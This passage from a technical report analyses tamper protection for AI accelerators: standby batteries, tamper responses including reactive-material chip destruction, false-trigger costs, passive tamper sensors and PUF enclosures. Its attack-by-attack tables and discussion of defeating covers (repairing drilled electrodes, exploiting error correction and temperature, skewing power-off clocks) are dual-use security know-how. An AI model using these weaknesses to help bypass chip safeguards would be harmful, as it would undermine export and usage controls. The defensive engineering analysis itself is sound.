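| Maxell solid-state cell, 8 mAh | 4.0 mm | 83 days | 6.7 days |
| Maxell solid-state coin cell, 35 mAh | 3.2 mm | 1 year | 29 days |
| Panasonic coin cell, 1,000 mAh | 7.7 mm | 28.5 years | 2.3 years |

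The times are nominal and leave out ageing, self-discharge and losses in voltage conversion.

The capacitor can last through a reboot, a move between racks or a short repair, but it would run out of charge before a ship left port. Cold is also a problem, because IBM allows its card to be shipped at −34°C but Eaton's normal range stops at −25°C. Eaton's *KR and KVR Supercapacitor* gives a wider range of −40°C to +85°C for parts run below their full rating.

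A capacitor is more useful alongside a battery than as a replacement for one. A 1 farad capacitor on the same supply line would preserve the key and power the sensors for hours or days, so a technician could change the cells without a temporary USB supply like the 4769's.

### Energy to sense and energy to respond

A battery that can keep the sensors running can also supply enough energy to erase the key. The controller draws 4 µA at 3 V, or 12 microwatts, which adds up to about 44 joules over six weeks. Erasing a key takes far less energy. A related chip, the DS3641, clears its entire kilobyte of key memory in less than 100 nanoseconds using an energy source on the chip, according to EEPower's *Dallas Semi Releases Secure Battery Backup Controller with 1kB Nonimprinting SRAM*. Even if it drew an ampere at 3 V for that long, it would use less than a millionth of a joule.

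Damaging the accelerator needs a burst of power that a coin cell cannot deliver. Panasonic's large cell can supply only 30 microamperes continuously, or 90 microwatts. Eaton's supercapacitor holds 15 joules at full voltage, but its internal resistance limits it to about a tenth of an ampere. A designer who wants to destroy circuits therefore needs another capacitor that can discharge quickly, and has to keep it charged.

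Suppose the capacitor is 100 microfarads at 50 V, which stores an eighth of a joule. (A chip's maker would have to measure how much energy it takes to ruin that chip.) With a perfect converter, the coin cell could charge the capacitor in about 23 minutes. That is much too long to wait after an alarm, so the capacitor has to stay charged all the time, and a leak of 1 µA at 50 V would draw almost 17 µA from the 3 V battery. Staying ready to destroy the chip can therefore use several times as much energy as monitoring it, and here it would cut the battery's nominal life from 28.5 years to about five and a half.

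### Three ways to disable the chip

Petrie and colleagues treat wiping secrets as the basic response to tampering and permanent disablement as an option. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator permanently.

The simplest tamper response is to charge large capacitors during normal operation and discharge them into critical parts of the chip when sensors detect an intrusion. This needs no change to the main die, so a maker could add it to an existing accelerator. As described, the capacitors drain after the power goes off, so an attacker can wait until the response no longer works. With a battery to run the sensors and top up the capacitors, it could work while the accelerator is in a crate. An accidental discharge would destroy the accelerator and possibly other parts on the board.

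Antifuses are more selective, because an accidental trigger would make the accelerator useless but should leave everything around it unharmed. The designer would spread thousands or millions of them across the die and make the chip depend on a particular pattern of connections, so that connecting more of them would permanently disable it. A unit without standby power cannot connect them. Even with a battery, the programming circuit would need its own reserve of energy and protection against an attacker who tries to disable it first. The maker also has to design the antifuses into the die years ahead.

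The third, more experimental method is to put a reactive material such as nanothermite on the chip. A small electrical pulse would ignite it, and the heat would destroy the circuits. The material stores the destructive energy and does not lose it in storage, so this method needs less battery energy than the other two, but it still needs a powered sensor to trigger the pulse. It is also the only one of the three designed to produce intense heat, and it could be triggered accidentally in a warehouse or an aircraft.

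Transport law may rule out flying an accelerator that combines a lithium standby cell with explosive or flammable material. The US rules bar shippers from packing lithium cells together with most explosives or with flammable solids for air transport. IATA's guidance applies the equivalent ban to cells shipped on their own, so it is less clear whether the ban covers a cell already installed in equipment. A maker would need an official classification of the finished unit before planning to ship it by air. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025) lists what the related approach of using explosive parts would require: permits for storage and handling, trained staff, containment, transport testing and a disposal procedure.

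All three methods need a powered sensor, so none of them lets an unpowered accelerator respond to tampering. Once there is a battery for the sensor, erasing the key is far easier than destroying the chip. Destroying the chip adds protection only when the attacker wants the accelerator more than the key, for example to run it without its usage limits.

### False triggers across a fleet

Suppose a maker ships 100,000 accelerators, each with a tamper response that permanently disables it, and 0.1% of the responses trigger by accident in transit. On average, 100 accelerators arrive disabled. If *P* is the price of one accelerator, the loss is 100*P*, or a thousandth of the shipment's value. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, and a maker would have to measure the real rate in trial shipments.

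That sounds tolerable, since Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept a security mechanism that adds 1–2% to costs, or 5% if regulations require it. Three journeys at the same rate, say to the server maker, to the customer and back from a repair, would add 0.3%.

In racks of 72, about 7% would contain at least one dead accelerator, or nearly 100 of the roughly 1,400 racks in the shipment. Each of these would need a replacement part and a visit from a technician before the customer could run it at full capacity.

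False triggers may also happen together. If each accelerator fails independently, the number lost per shipment will nearly always be between 70 and 130. But cold, the most likely cause on IBM's card, affects everything in the same hold. If whole consignments of 1,000 units fail at once, the average loss is still 100, but nine shipments in ten lose nothing and the tenth usually loses 1,000. A maker could insure against that, but insurance would do little to help a data centre waiting for those machines. A design fault or a false command could disable the entire fleet. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

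False triggers cost much less if the lockout is recoverable, meaning that the alarm disables the accelerator only until the maker has inspected it and issued a new key. Suppose the inspection takes three weeks, which is about 2% of a three-year working life, freight and labour cost another 3% of the price, and 5% of the units cannot be recovered. Each false trigger then costs a tenth of the price of an accelerator, and the total falls from 100*P* to 10*P*.

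The saving weakens security, because an attacker can now try to get a compromised unit through the inspection. Smith and Weingart found no reliable way to tell a revived card from a good copy. Most of the units inspected would also not have been tampered with. If attackers had opened ten units in the same shipment and every alarm had worked, they would have opened only one in eleven of the returned accelerators. Staff who have just cleared ten harmless units may not inspect the next one carefully.

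A graded response can reduce the number of returns. According to Analog Devices' *DS3660*, the DS3660 chip divides its key memory into eight banks, and the designer can choose which events clear which banks. The chip also records the type and time of an event. A broken mesh could erase the device key, while a brief warm spell merely locks the accelerator. The maker could then check the recorded time against the flight's temperature log. Because the key stays in memory while the unit is locked, events that might help an attacker extract it, such as severe cold, should still erase it.

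### When a battery is worth having

The economic test compares the harm that a battery would prevent with what it costs. For each accelerator, let *q* be the chance of a break-in that only the battery would defeat, *H* the harm from such a break-in, *B* the cost of fitting and maintaining the battery, *f* the false-trigger rate and *L* the loss from each false trigger. The battery is worth having if

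$$qH > B + fL$$

With the figures above, *fL* for each journey is 0.1% of the accelerator's price for permanent disablement and 0.01% for recoverable lockout. *H* can be much larger than the price of one accelerator if the stolen key lets someone fake the location of a smuggled machine or decrypt a valuable model. It is smaller if the maker can quickly detect the theft and cancel the key. *q* is the hardest to estimate, and it should exclude break-ins that guards, seals or a check at power-up would have dealt with in time.

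Standby power makes sense only if the unit holds a secret that an attacker could read while it is switched off, and if losing battery power destroys that secret. A battery adds much less protection if the key does not exist until power returns, as in designs that derive it from the enclosure. Someone also has to track how long each unit has been in storage and replace its battery in time, which is realistic in a maker's own warehouse but much less so in a reseller's.

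An accelerator that meets these conditions should probably have its coin cell on the board, where a technician can replace it, and a capacitor to supply power during the replacement. The key memory and its controller belong inside the mesh with the accelerator. In transit, the alarm should erase the key without damaging the chip, because the maker can then install a new key. Permanently disabling the chip makes more sense after installation, when the temperature is steady, the main supply can keep the capacitors charged, and the owner may be the person tampering with it.

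## What an unpowered package can record for later reading

An intrusion can change an accelerator package that has no power, even though the package cannot signal the intrusion at the time. A drill can cut a conductor, and a hot-air tool can drain charge from a memory cell. The accelerator's circuits can measure such a change when power returns, or an inspector can check for it sooner with an instrument. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure meant only to provide tamper evidence would probably not need a battery.

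A change is useful as a record only if it lasts until the next check and the attacker cannot undo it. Warmth left by a soldering iron is gone within the hour. A cut track on an exposed surface lasts for years, but anyone with a soldering iron can bridge it. Some records also change without any attack. *Attack resilient architecture to replace embedded Flash with STTRAM in homogeneous IoTs* (2016) proposes magnetic memory cells that would reveal a magnetic attack on an unpowered device. The cells have to hold their data for longer than the device will be off, because otherwise a lost bit could result from either an attack or the passage of time.

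Most of these measurements are meaningless without enrolment, the first trusted measurement, taken at the factory. None of the experiments below used an AI accelerator. The closest test objects were a server, a programmable chip made of several dies, and a packaged chip with a tiny identification chip inside it.

### Broken conductors and brittle silicon

A conductor cut while the package is unpowered stays cut, and a circuit can measure its resistance at power-up in a fraction of a second. Shipping should cause few false alarms, because copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius. A swing of 40 degrees therefore changes it by about 16%, while a clean break makes it practically infinite.

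The weakness is that an attacker has until the next power-up to repair the damage. Hidden, non-metallic conductors like IBM's make repairs harder but don't rule them out.

Silicon is much harder to mend than wire. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes SHIELD, a completed programme by the US defence research agency to eliminate counterfeit chips from the supply chain. Its contractors developed a "dielet", a chip 0.1 mm square that goes inside another chip's package and is meant to be too fragile to remove intact. The engineering laboratory Draper worked on the fragility. Freifeld and Chaparala, in *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, describe a test wafer 10 micrometres thick with trenches 7 micrometres deep etched into its back, leaving 3 micrometres of silicon in places. Prying or grinding should either break such a chip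 or strain it enough to change how its circuits behave.

Some of Draper's trench patterns made the silicon stronger, so a maker would have to test each design. A full-size compute die weakened this much would probably not survive assembly and years of heating and cooling, but a small security chip next to it might.

### Capacitance and impedance

A cover can also record damage that leaves every conductor in one piece. Two electrodes separated by an insulator have a capacitance of roughly

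$$C = \frac{\varepsilon A}{d}$$

where *A* is the area in which they overlap, *d* is the distance between them, and *ε* depends on the insulator. A hole reduces *A*, and peeling the layers apart increases *d*. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes covers that work this way, a form of the battery-free enclosure that Obermaier and Immler prefer.

Damage is hard to distinguish from the effects of temperature and humidity. If two electrodes overlap over 10 mm², a hole 0.3 mm across removes 0.7% of that area, and a change in temperature or humidity could easily shift the capacitance by as much. But such a change affects all the electrodes in a similar way, while a hole affects only the few it passes through. A circuit that compares neighbouring electrodes can therefore detect smaller holes than one that checks each electrode against a fixed limit.

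The accelerator's power wiring allows a similar measurement without a cover. Current reaches each die through the board, the package and the die's own metal layers, which all contribute to the wiring's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Parts on the board account for most of the impedance at low frequencies, and the package and die account for most of it at high frequencies. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) applies this to detecting fake chips, on the reasoning that a change in the die should change the impedance of the whole network.

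In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) used one die to check its neighbours. They worked on a programmable chip whose dies sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Accelerators with HBM have a similar layout. One version of the design has 32 monitoring blocks on the checking die, each with a circuit that draws bursts of current at a chosen frequency and a sensor that measures the resulting ripple in the supply voltage. A physical change elsewhere on the shared power wiring alters the ripple. Monfared and colleagues demonstrated the method on added malicious circuits and on tampering with the interposer. How it would respond to a replaced memory stack or a thinned die can so far only be inferred.

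The sensors were made from the chip's reprogrammable logic, but a GPU maker would have to design them into the die. The die that does the checking must also be intact. The verifier picks a random combination of blocks and frequencies each time so that an attacker can't replay old answers, and an outside party can compare the result with measurements from the factory.

*Parasitic Circus* (2024) identifies the need for a trusted sample as a significant drawback of impedance checks. Measuring each accelerator at the factory would provide a reference, but it could not reveal changes made before that measurement. Ageing capacitors on the board and any legitimate repair would also shift the low-frequency readings.

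### Radio waves inside the case

Anti-tamper radio uses two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits across a range of frequencies, the other receives, and the pattern of echoes depends on everything in the case. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues tested this in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) with a robot that lowered needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, they detected a needle as thin as 0.1 mm once it was 16 mm deep. In a working Dell server, over ten days of changing load, they could mostly distinguish a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm from normal operation.

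The server had blind regions, and only 117 of the 170 holes through which a needle could enter lay over the area that the antennas covered well. Fans and temperature changes also altered the echoes. Staat and colleagues reduced this problem by first recording 300 normal measurements and discarding the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Each transition, such as starting the fans, caused a step in the readings, so a power-up check should run before the fans start and compare the result with a reference taken in the same state.

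Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, repeated the needle test at 250 positions in a desktop computer, using needles 0.3 mm thick inserted 20 mm deep. With 7 GHz of radio spectrum, they missed none of the needles, but using that much spectrum may break radio regulations. With a 20 MHz band, they missed 77.2%. The case also held a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch, which stayed in one setting during that test. When they tried 50 random settings in the same band, the share of misses ranged from 36% to 70%.

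These results come from systems that were measuring while the needle was inside, so they are much weaker evidence about a machine that is off. Both teams drilled many holes in their lids beforehand and reported that the holes had a negligible effect on the radio shielding. So if an attacker probes an unpowered server and then withdraws the needle, the echoes should return almost exactly to their factory pattern. A check at power-up would reveal an object left inside or a part that had moved, but probably not a hole.

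Staat and colleagues' design requires a battery and treats any loss of power as a loss of integrity, since someone could have altered the radio while it was off. The speakers in the Chaos Communication Congress talk *Enclosure-PUF*, one of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper, were more optimistic and proposed deriving keys from the echoes so that the case would need no alarm or erasure circuit.

The method also suits a tray or a server better than an accelerator package. At 9 GHz the wavelength is 3.3 cm, and the region within a quarter of a wavelength (8 mm) of a metal wall is fairly insensitive. An accelerator package is thinner than that. Rough handling could also cause false alarms, because a cable that shifts in transit would look like tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype's detection tests used only metal probes.

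### Glitter in resin

Random patterns work as a record because an attacker who disturbs one cannot put every particle back in place. The idea goes back to a 2002 experiment described in *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023). Researchers shone a laser through a cheap epoxy token and recorded the speckle pattern that came out. A hole about half a millimetre wide and 1 mm deep changed the pattern strongly. Reading the token required careful alignment, which is awkward in a product.

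In *Glitter PUF*, Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues (2025) replaced the laser with a camera. They put a small camera and five LEDs in the middle of a circuit board, poured clear resin mixed with glitter over everything, and closed the box so that no light could get in. At power-up, the camera photographs the glitter and the device compares the picture with the one from enrolment. Light bounces between many particles before reaching the camera, so a hole outside the camera's view can still change the picture.

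To imitate ageing, they cycled the box 23 times between −10°C and 60°C. The picture drifted at first and then settled, so they recommend enrolling a unit only after about 20 cycles. In the thesis behind the paper, Moeskops found that temperature mainly added noise to the red part of the picture, while drilling produced local hotspots. As with capacitive covers, this difference helps distinguish damage from the effects of temperature.

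A drill size of around 1 mm is a safer detection limit to plan with than the 0.1 mm that Moeskops and colleagues report. In one of their configurations, the number of matching segments fell sharply at around 1 mm. Their data do not support the 0.1 mm limit, because a picture taken before any drilling matched the reference about as poorly as the one taken after the 0.1 mm hole. Something other than the hole must have changed the picture.

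The check takes about a quarter of an hour, because the device averages 20 pictures and most settings needed exposures of 40 to 55 seconds. Brighter lights would shorten the exposures. The delay hardly matters after six weeks in a crate, but it would if the check ran after every reboot.

Heat is the larger obstacle for an accelerator. Resin conducts heat poorly, so it cannot cover the face of a die that gives off a kilowatt. It could fill the space around the package and protect the board's wiring, but this would make repairs nearly impossible. The resin there might also get hotter than 60°C, the temperature used in the ageing test. A simpler version is a patch of glitter on the outside of the unit, which an inspector could check without power by photographing it and comparing the photo with the factory's.

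### Heat, X-rays and shock

A floating gate is a conductor completely surrounded by insulation. Electrons placed on it can stay there for years, which is how flash memory stores data. Freifeld and Chaparala turned one into a sensor for SHIELD by enlarging the area where the gate meets the insulation. Heat or radiation frees charges in the insulation, which cancel part of the gate's charge. A lower voltage at the next reading indicates more exposure. Below a certain energy the loss levels off, so ordinary surroundings should not drain the sensor.

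The Draper team tested the sensor with repeated soldering cycles, each with about 90 seconds above 200°C. No legitimate shipment gets nearly that hot, but assembly does. When a server maker solders the package to a board, the sensor records one heat event, or more if the board goes through the oven again, so the factory has to state how many events to expect. An extra event suggests that somebody removed the package and soldered it back, possibly for an honest repair.

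X-rays drain the gate as well. A dose of 700 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) shifted the voltage about as much as one soldering cycle. Freifeld and Chaparala put a typical three-dimensional X-ray scan of a chip at around 20,000 rad, nearly 30 times as much. Baggage scanners normally deliver far less than one rad, so freight screening should leave no visible trace. A single flat X-ray image might also leave no visible trace.

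Metal can keep X-rays from reaching the sensor. A quarter-millimetre sheet of Kovar, an alloy used for package lids, would have blocked all the X-rays in Draper's test. The copper above an accelerator could also block soft X-rays, but an attacker would then need harder ones to see the circuits, and some of those would reach the sensor. A single sensor also cannot distinguish a moderate dose of X-rays from a soldering cycle. A second sensor under a small metal shield would help, because the shield would stop soft X-rays but not heat.

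An inspector can read a dielet while the accelerator is off. Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, describe one embedded in the package of a Xilinx programmable chip. A handheld reader powers it by radio and connects it to a server that holds a copy of its secret key. The exchange takes one or two seconds. That demonstration checked identity, but according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019), DARPA was testing two prototypes that could also report changes in temperature and exposure to light.

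Such a reader would let warehouse staff detect tampering sooner, because they could check a package on arrival without switching it on. They would have to check it before anyone fitted a cooling plate, since the metal would probably block the signal.

Shock is harder to record usefully. *A Self-powered Analog Sensor-data-logging Device based on Fowler-Nordheim Dynamical Systems* (Mehta, Aono and Chakrabartty, 2020) describes a device with two floating gates whose voltages change as electrons slowly tunnel onto them. One gate is connected to a signal that speeds up the tunnelling, so the voltage difference between the gates records how much signal has arrived. The signal can come from a piezoelectric element, which produces a voltage when shaken. In one test, the researchers cut the power for an hour, applied a pulse halfway through, and still found the difference afterwards.

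The difference between the two gates fades over time. A 10 mV record should stay above the noise for about 300,000 seconds, or three and a half days, which is much shorter than a sea voyage. The device also records only the total shaking it receives, not when it happened, so a lorry on a bad road might leave a larger record than somebody carefully opening a lid.

### Clocks that run without power

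A clock that restarts whenever an accelerator's power goes off can show that someone switched the accelerator on, though not that someone drilled the package. Suppose the accelerator has been in a crate for six weeks according to the custody record, but its clock reads three days. Someone must have powered it during those six weeks.

The simplest clock is a capacitor that slowly discharges through a resistance *R*. If its voltage has fallen from $V_0$ to *V*, the time without power is

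$$t = RC \ln\frac{V_0}{V}$$

Hester, Tobias and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Clocks for Batteryless Sensing Devices*, built a clock of this kind and a second one, TARDIS, that needs only ordinary static memory. TARDIS fills the memory with ones before the power goes off. As the leftover voltage on the supply line drains, different cells lose their data at different voltages, so the share of lost bits indicates how long the power has been off.

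TARDIS can measure time without power only within a window. With a 10-microfarad capacitor on the supply, no bits changed for the first 175 seconds and all the losses came in the next 50. Outside that window, it shows only that less than 175 seconds or more than 225 have passed. Hester and colleagues estimated that with a capacitor a thousand times larger, the losses would begin after about 40 hours. If that scaling holds, timing a six-week voyage would need a quarter of a farad, and leakage inside a capacitor that large would spoil the estimate.

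*Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems* (Maruszewski, Duffee and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a clock that uses an array of magnetic memory cells instead of stored charge. The cells are designed to flip at random after a typical time. The circuit sets them all the same way before power goes off and measures the array's resistance when power returns. In simulations based on 21 real cells, FLINT timed gaps of up to 938 seconds (nearly 16 minutes) with an average error within 10%. Cells with a higher energy barrier between their two states would time longer gaps without using more energy.

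Temperature is the problem on a long trip. A cell's typical time before flipping is

$$\tau = \tau_0 \, e^{E_b / k_B T}$$

where $E_b$ is the energy barrier, *T* the absolute temperature, $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant, and $\tau_0$ usually about a nanosecond. For cells that take six weeks to flip at 25°C, the exponent is about 36. At 60°C it falls to 32, and the clock runs roughly 43 times faster. FLINT can correct for temperature, but a thermometer read at power-up gives only the temperature at that moment. Correcting a six-week reading would take a temperature log for the whole trip.

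Floating gates can also keep time. *SPoTKD* (2021) gives the voltage of such a timer as

$$V(t) = \frac{a}{\ln(bt + c)}$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the device. Each electron that tunnels onto the gate makes it harder for the next to follow, so the voltage changes more and more slowly. The timer can cover long periods, but a small error in the voltage corresponds to a larger error in time as the weeks pass.

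An attacker can also interfere with the clock. Hester and colleagues found that memory decayed at least ten times faster when the supply line was connected to ground than when it was left disconnected. Someone who had secretly switched a unit on could use this to make the clock show a longer gap. A permanent counter that increases at every start would be a simpler way to catch many secret power-ups, provided the attacker doesn't stop the chip before it updates the counter.

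### Seven intrusions, and what each would leave behind

The ratings below are extrapolated from the experiments to an accelerator that is off throughout the attack and is next measured at power-up, after the attacker has removed all tools and neatly reassembled the unit. "Cover" means a mesh or a capacitive layer around the package, "glitter" means resin around the package and over the board, and "charge sensor" means Draper's floating gate. The radio is in the tray.

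| Intrusion | Detected | Possibly detected | Not detected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid lifted | Cover; glitter, if it spans the joint | Radio | Charge sensor, impedance, clock | Lifting the lid tears whatever is bonded across the joint. Radio depends on how well the lid goes back. |
| Package drilled | Cover; glitter, from about 1 mm | Impedance | Radio, charge sensor, clock | The hole is permanent, but it barely affects radio waves once the drill is out. |
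| Die thinned from the back | – | Cover, impedance, brittle security chip | Glitter, radio, charge sensor, clock | The back of the die is the path for heat, which leaves little room for a cover. |
| Memory stack removed | Memory test at power-up | Cover, charge sensor, impedance | Glitter, radio, clock | A missing stack does not respond. A replacement would, but fitting it takes heat. |
| Board pins connected | Glitter, if it covers the pins | Clock | Cover, charge sensor, radio, impedance | A clip leaves no damage. The clock helps only if the attacker applied power. |
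| X-ray imaging | Charge sensor, at the dose of a full scan | – | Cover, glitter, radio, impedance, clock | X-rays drain stored charge but leave wires and resin as they were. |
| Whole package swapped | Dielet or device key; cover and glitter, if the factory's reference is kept elsewhere | Impedance, radio | Charge sensor, clock | The substitute has intact records of its own. |

Thinning the die is the most worrying attack in the table, because it gives an attacker access to the circuits and nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to record it on a chip that runs this hot. Petrie and Aarne point out that a cover between the die and the cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Putting the keys on a separate, cooler security chip would avoid part of the problem, since a maker could wrap that chip completely or make it brittle.

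Detecting a swap depends on where the reference measurements are stored. As with attestation, a genuine substitute passes if it only has to match its own records. If the manufacturer holds the factory measurements, listed by serial number and customer, the substitute's random pattern won't match the original's, even though the substitute is undamaged.

A designer starting with a current accelerator would benefit most from combining a cover that the unit measures each time it starts with a charge sensor for heat and X-rays. The two miss different kinds of tampering, and neither adds much to the package's height. The board's pins would still be exposed. Covering them with resin would make the board very hard to repair, so a buyer who expects to replace parts may prefer a sealed enclosure around the whole tray.

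## Making a break-in destroy the key without power

An accelerator that measures its cover at every start can use the measurements to compute its device key as well as to check for damage. If it stores no copy of the key, a hole in the cover changes the measurements and nobody can compute the key again. The key is lost at the moment of the break-in, without a sensor, battery or erasure circuit, but nobody learns of the loss until somebody switches the unit on.

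Such a cover is a physical unclonable function (PUF), like the enclosures that Obermaier and Immler prefer to batteries. Its key comes from random manufacturing variations, such as the rough edges of etched copper tracks. Some chips contain PUFs made from their own memory cells, but drilling a hole elsewhere in the package doesn't change the values those cells produce. The PUF therefore has to be the enclosure itself, so that an intruder has to go through it and destroys the key.

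### From enrolment to live monitoring

A PUF never gives exactly the same reading twice, because of noise, temperature and ageing, but a cryptographic key must be correct in every bit. At enrolment in the factory, the unit therefore also produces helper data, which is correction data it can keep in ordinary memory, where an attacker may read it. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) describes two kinds, one for rounding each reading and one for correcting the readings that are still wrong.

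For the rounding, the designer divides the range of possible readings into intervals and gives each interval a symbol. Suppose the intervals are 500 units wide and one cell of the enclosure reads 1,980 at enrolment, near the top of the interval from 1,500 to 2,000. The unit stores the offset to the interval's centre, −230, as helper data. If the cell reads 2,060 a month later, the unit adds −230 and gets 1,830, which is in the original interval. Without the helper data, the reading would fall in the next interval.

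The second kind uses an error-correcting code, a set of symbol sequences (codewords) so different from each other that a decoder can recognise one even with some symbols wrong. Let *S* be the sequence of symbols from all the cells. At enrolment, the unit picks a random codeword *C* and stores

$$W = C + S$$

When power returns, it measures the cells again, gets a slightly different sequence *S′*, and computes

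$$W - S' = C + (S - S')$$

If only a few cells have changed, this is the original codeword with a few errors. The decoder removes the errors, and subtracting *C* from *W* gives the original *S*. The key can be a hash of *S* or the random number that selected the codeword. In the second case, the owner can give the same enclosure a new key by enrolling it again.

The rest of the startup is best documented for a cover described in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018). When power returns, a controller under the cover begins sending two "heartbeat" signals to the computer it protects. The controller checks the cover's tracks for breaks and short circuits, measures the cells and derives the key, which decrypts and authenticates the data that the computer needs. After that, the controller keeps measuring the cells to detect tampering,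 and compares each new reading with the startup reading and the previous one. If either difference is too large, it erases the decrypted secrets and stops the heartbeat.

### From a coated chip to a covered board

Tuyls and colleagues proposed an early version in 2006, the coating PUF, which is a layer of randomly arranged particles on top of a single chip. The chip measures the layer's capacitance from below. Immler and colleagues object that every chip on a board would need its own costly coating, that the wiring between the chips would remain open to attack, and that the design does not protect against attacks on a running chip.

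Two later designs enclose a whole board. The first, *B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018), is an envelope about 0.3 mm thick that wraps around the board's casing. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes separated by plastic, and each crossing between an electrode in one layer and an electrode in the other forms a capacitor. A circuit measures the differences between neighbouring capacitors, which gives 128 values. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* puts their total randomness at 560 bits at most.

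The second is the cover whose startup is described above. It uses the same principle but lies over the top and bottom of the board, and ordinary makers of flexible circuit boards can produce it. The researchers measured 115 covers, each 14 cm square. Each capacitor has about 50 picofarads, and neighbours typically differ by around 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of that. Such small differences are hard for an attacker to read with a probe, because even a very fine probe adds more than 20 femtofarads of its own. X-ray images showed the tracks clearly, even through a copper shield, but the researchers found nothing in them that revealed the values.

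*FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and colleagues, 2021) added a plan for the envelope's whole life, including shipment, and a way to re-enrol it. After a rough journey, a customer could re-enrol the envelope to replace the factory's reference with a fresh one, so that drift doesn't build up. Re-enrolment is safe only if the unit first recovers its old key. Otherwise, somebody could drill the envelope in transit and then enrol the damaged version.

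### What a drill does to the key

The tracks on the cover and the gaps between them are each 0.1 mm wide, so a 0.3 mm hole always cuts at least one electrode in each layer. A cut electrode in one layer affects 16 of the 128 values, and one in the other layer affects eight. The two electrodes share one value, so the hole should spoil at least 23 values.

Immler and colleagues drilled several covers and, in two of the attacks, reconnected the cut electrodes. They estimated that each value contributes at least 3.46 bits of randomness that an attacker would have to guess.

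| Attack | Values spoiled, out of 128 | Bits lost, at 3.46 per value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | 127 | 439 |
| 0.3 mm hole in the middle of an electrode | 47 | 163 |
| 5 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 18 | 62 |
| 0.3 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 8 | 28 |

The two repaired holes are the worrying ones. The 5 mm hole was big enough to hold a probe over a chip, although the researchers made the attack easier by opening the chip and repairing one layer from the inside before they fitted the cover. The repaired 0.3 mm hole left only 28 bits to guess, or a few hundred million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. Immler and colleagues concede this but know of no way to exploit such a small hole on its own.

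The controller measures each capacitor's full capacitance as well as the differences, and the full capacitances clearly showed both repairs. But the controller uses them only to trigger an alarm after power-up, not to derive the key. An attacker can avoid the alarm by copying the difference measurements off a wire and computing the key on a separate computer. Immler and colleagues suggest including the full capacitances in the key derivation, which would prevent this attack.

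They had no suitable laser to test one further attack, patching the hole with a piece of another cover. They expect the patch to change the readings, since covers differed noticeably from batch to batch.

### Why tolerating temperature also tolerates small holes

Capacitance readings from the cover are rounded to intervals about 500 units wide, where a unit is roughly 13 attofarads (millionths of a picofarad). According to the formula Immler and colleagues used, about half of that width allows for measurement noise and half for drift between −20°C and +60°C. Damage that moves a reading by less than 250 units will therefore usually leave the rounded value unchanged.

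The error-correcting code gives an attacker more help. In the temperature tests, up to about five values could still come out wrong, so the code has to correct at least five. A Reed–Solomon code, one of the types the team considered, needs two redundant symbols for each wrong value it corrects. If an attacker knows which values the drill destroyed, the decoder doesn't have to find the errors first, so the redundancy needed to correct five wrong values is enough to fill in ten missing ones.

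The repaired 0.3 mm hole spoiled only eight values, so this attacker would not have to guess any. An unrepaired hole that spoils 23 values would destroy about 80 bits but leave the attacker only 13 values, or about 45 bits, to guess. Both results assume that the attacker has read all the undamaged values.

An attacker can also choose the temperature. At the temperature used for enrolment, an undamaged unit's readings need almost no error correction. Nearly all of the correction allowance is then available for errors caused by a hole, so a unit with a hole in it may still start normally.

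Temperature drift may also be larger than the cover's designers assumed. They took it to be below 130 units, based on a representative group of values. *The Wiretap Channel* later analysed data from the same covers and found that most values moved by up to 700 units at temperature extremes, and some by 1,500. The paper's own design works only between 5°C and 35°C.

Temperature affects the key only while the unit is measuring, so that range is less of a problem in shipping than it sounds. Unlike IBM's card, a PUF enclosure can get very cold in an aircraft hold and still produce its key after warming up, as long as the cold has not changed it permanently. The published tests stop at −20°C, so a buyer would want colder tests. If a reading fails because the unit is too hot or too cold, the owner can wait and try again.

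Ageing is harder to undo, but the results so far are encouraging. Immler and colleagues repeatedly dried covers at up to 110°C and then kept them at 90°C in 85% humidity. Most values returned to within 30 units of their enrolment readings. The exceptions were in loose flaps that a finished product would hold in place with resin.

### How many cells a secure key needs

*The Wiretap Channel* proposes a way to correct the owner's errors without helping the attacker, based on a 1975 result in information theory by Aaron Wyner. If an eavesdropper receives a message with more errors than the intended recipient does, the sender can encode it so that only the recipient can read it. Here the message is the key, and the eavesdropper is the attacker, who has to drill through the enclosure to read it.

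The code sorts its 128 positions into three groups. Positions that are unreliable even for the owner carry a fixed value. Those that the attacker could also read carry random filler, and the rest carry the secret. With eight intervals per cell, 102 positions were reliable for the owner, and at three bits each they hold 306 bits. An attacker could read 22 of them, and the paper estimates that recovering the rest would be as hard as guessing 100 bits. In simulations at 20°C, the unit failed to recover its key between one and four times in a million.

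Maringer and Hiller show that the 100-bit figure cannot be right. A 0.3 mm hole destroys 23 cells, and each cell holds three bits, so the attacker is missing 69 bits at most. They also calculate that any scheme of this kind needs at least 389 cells for 100 bits of security, and the enclosure has 128.

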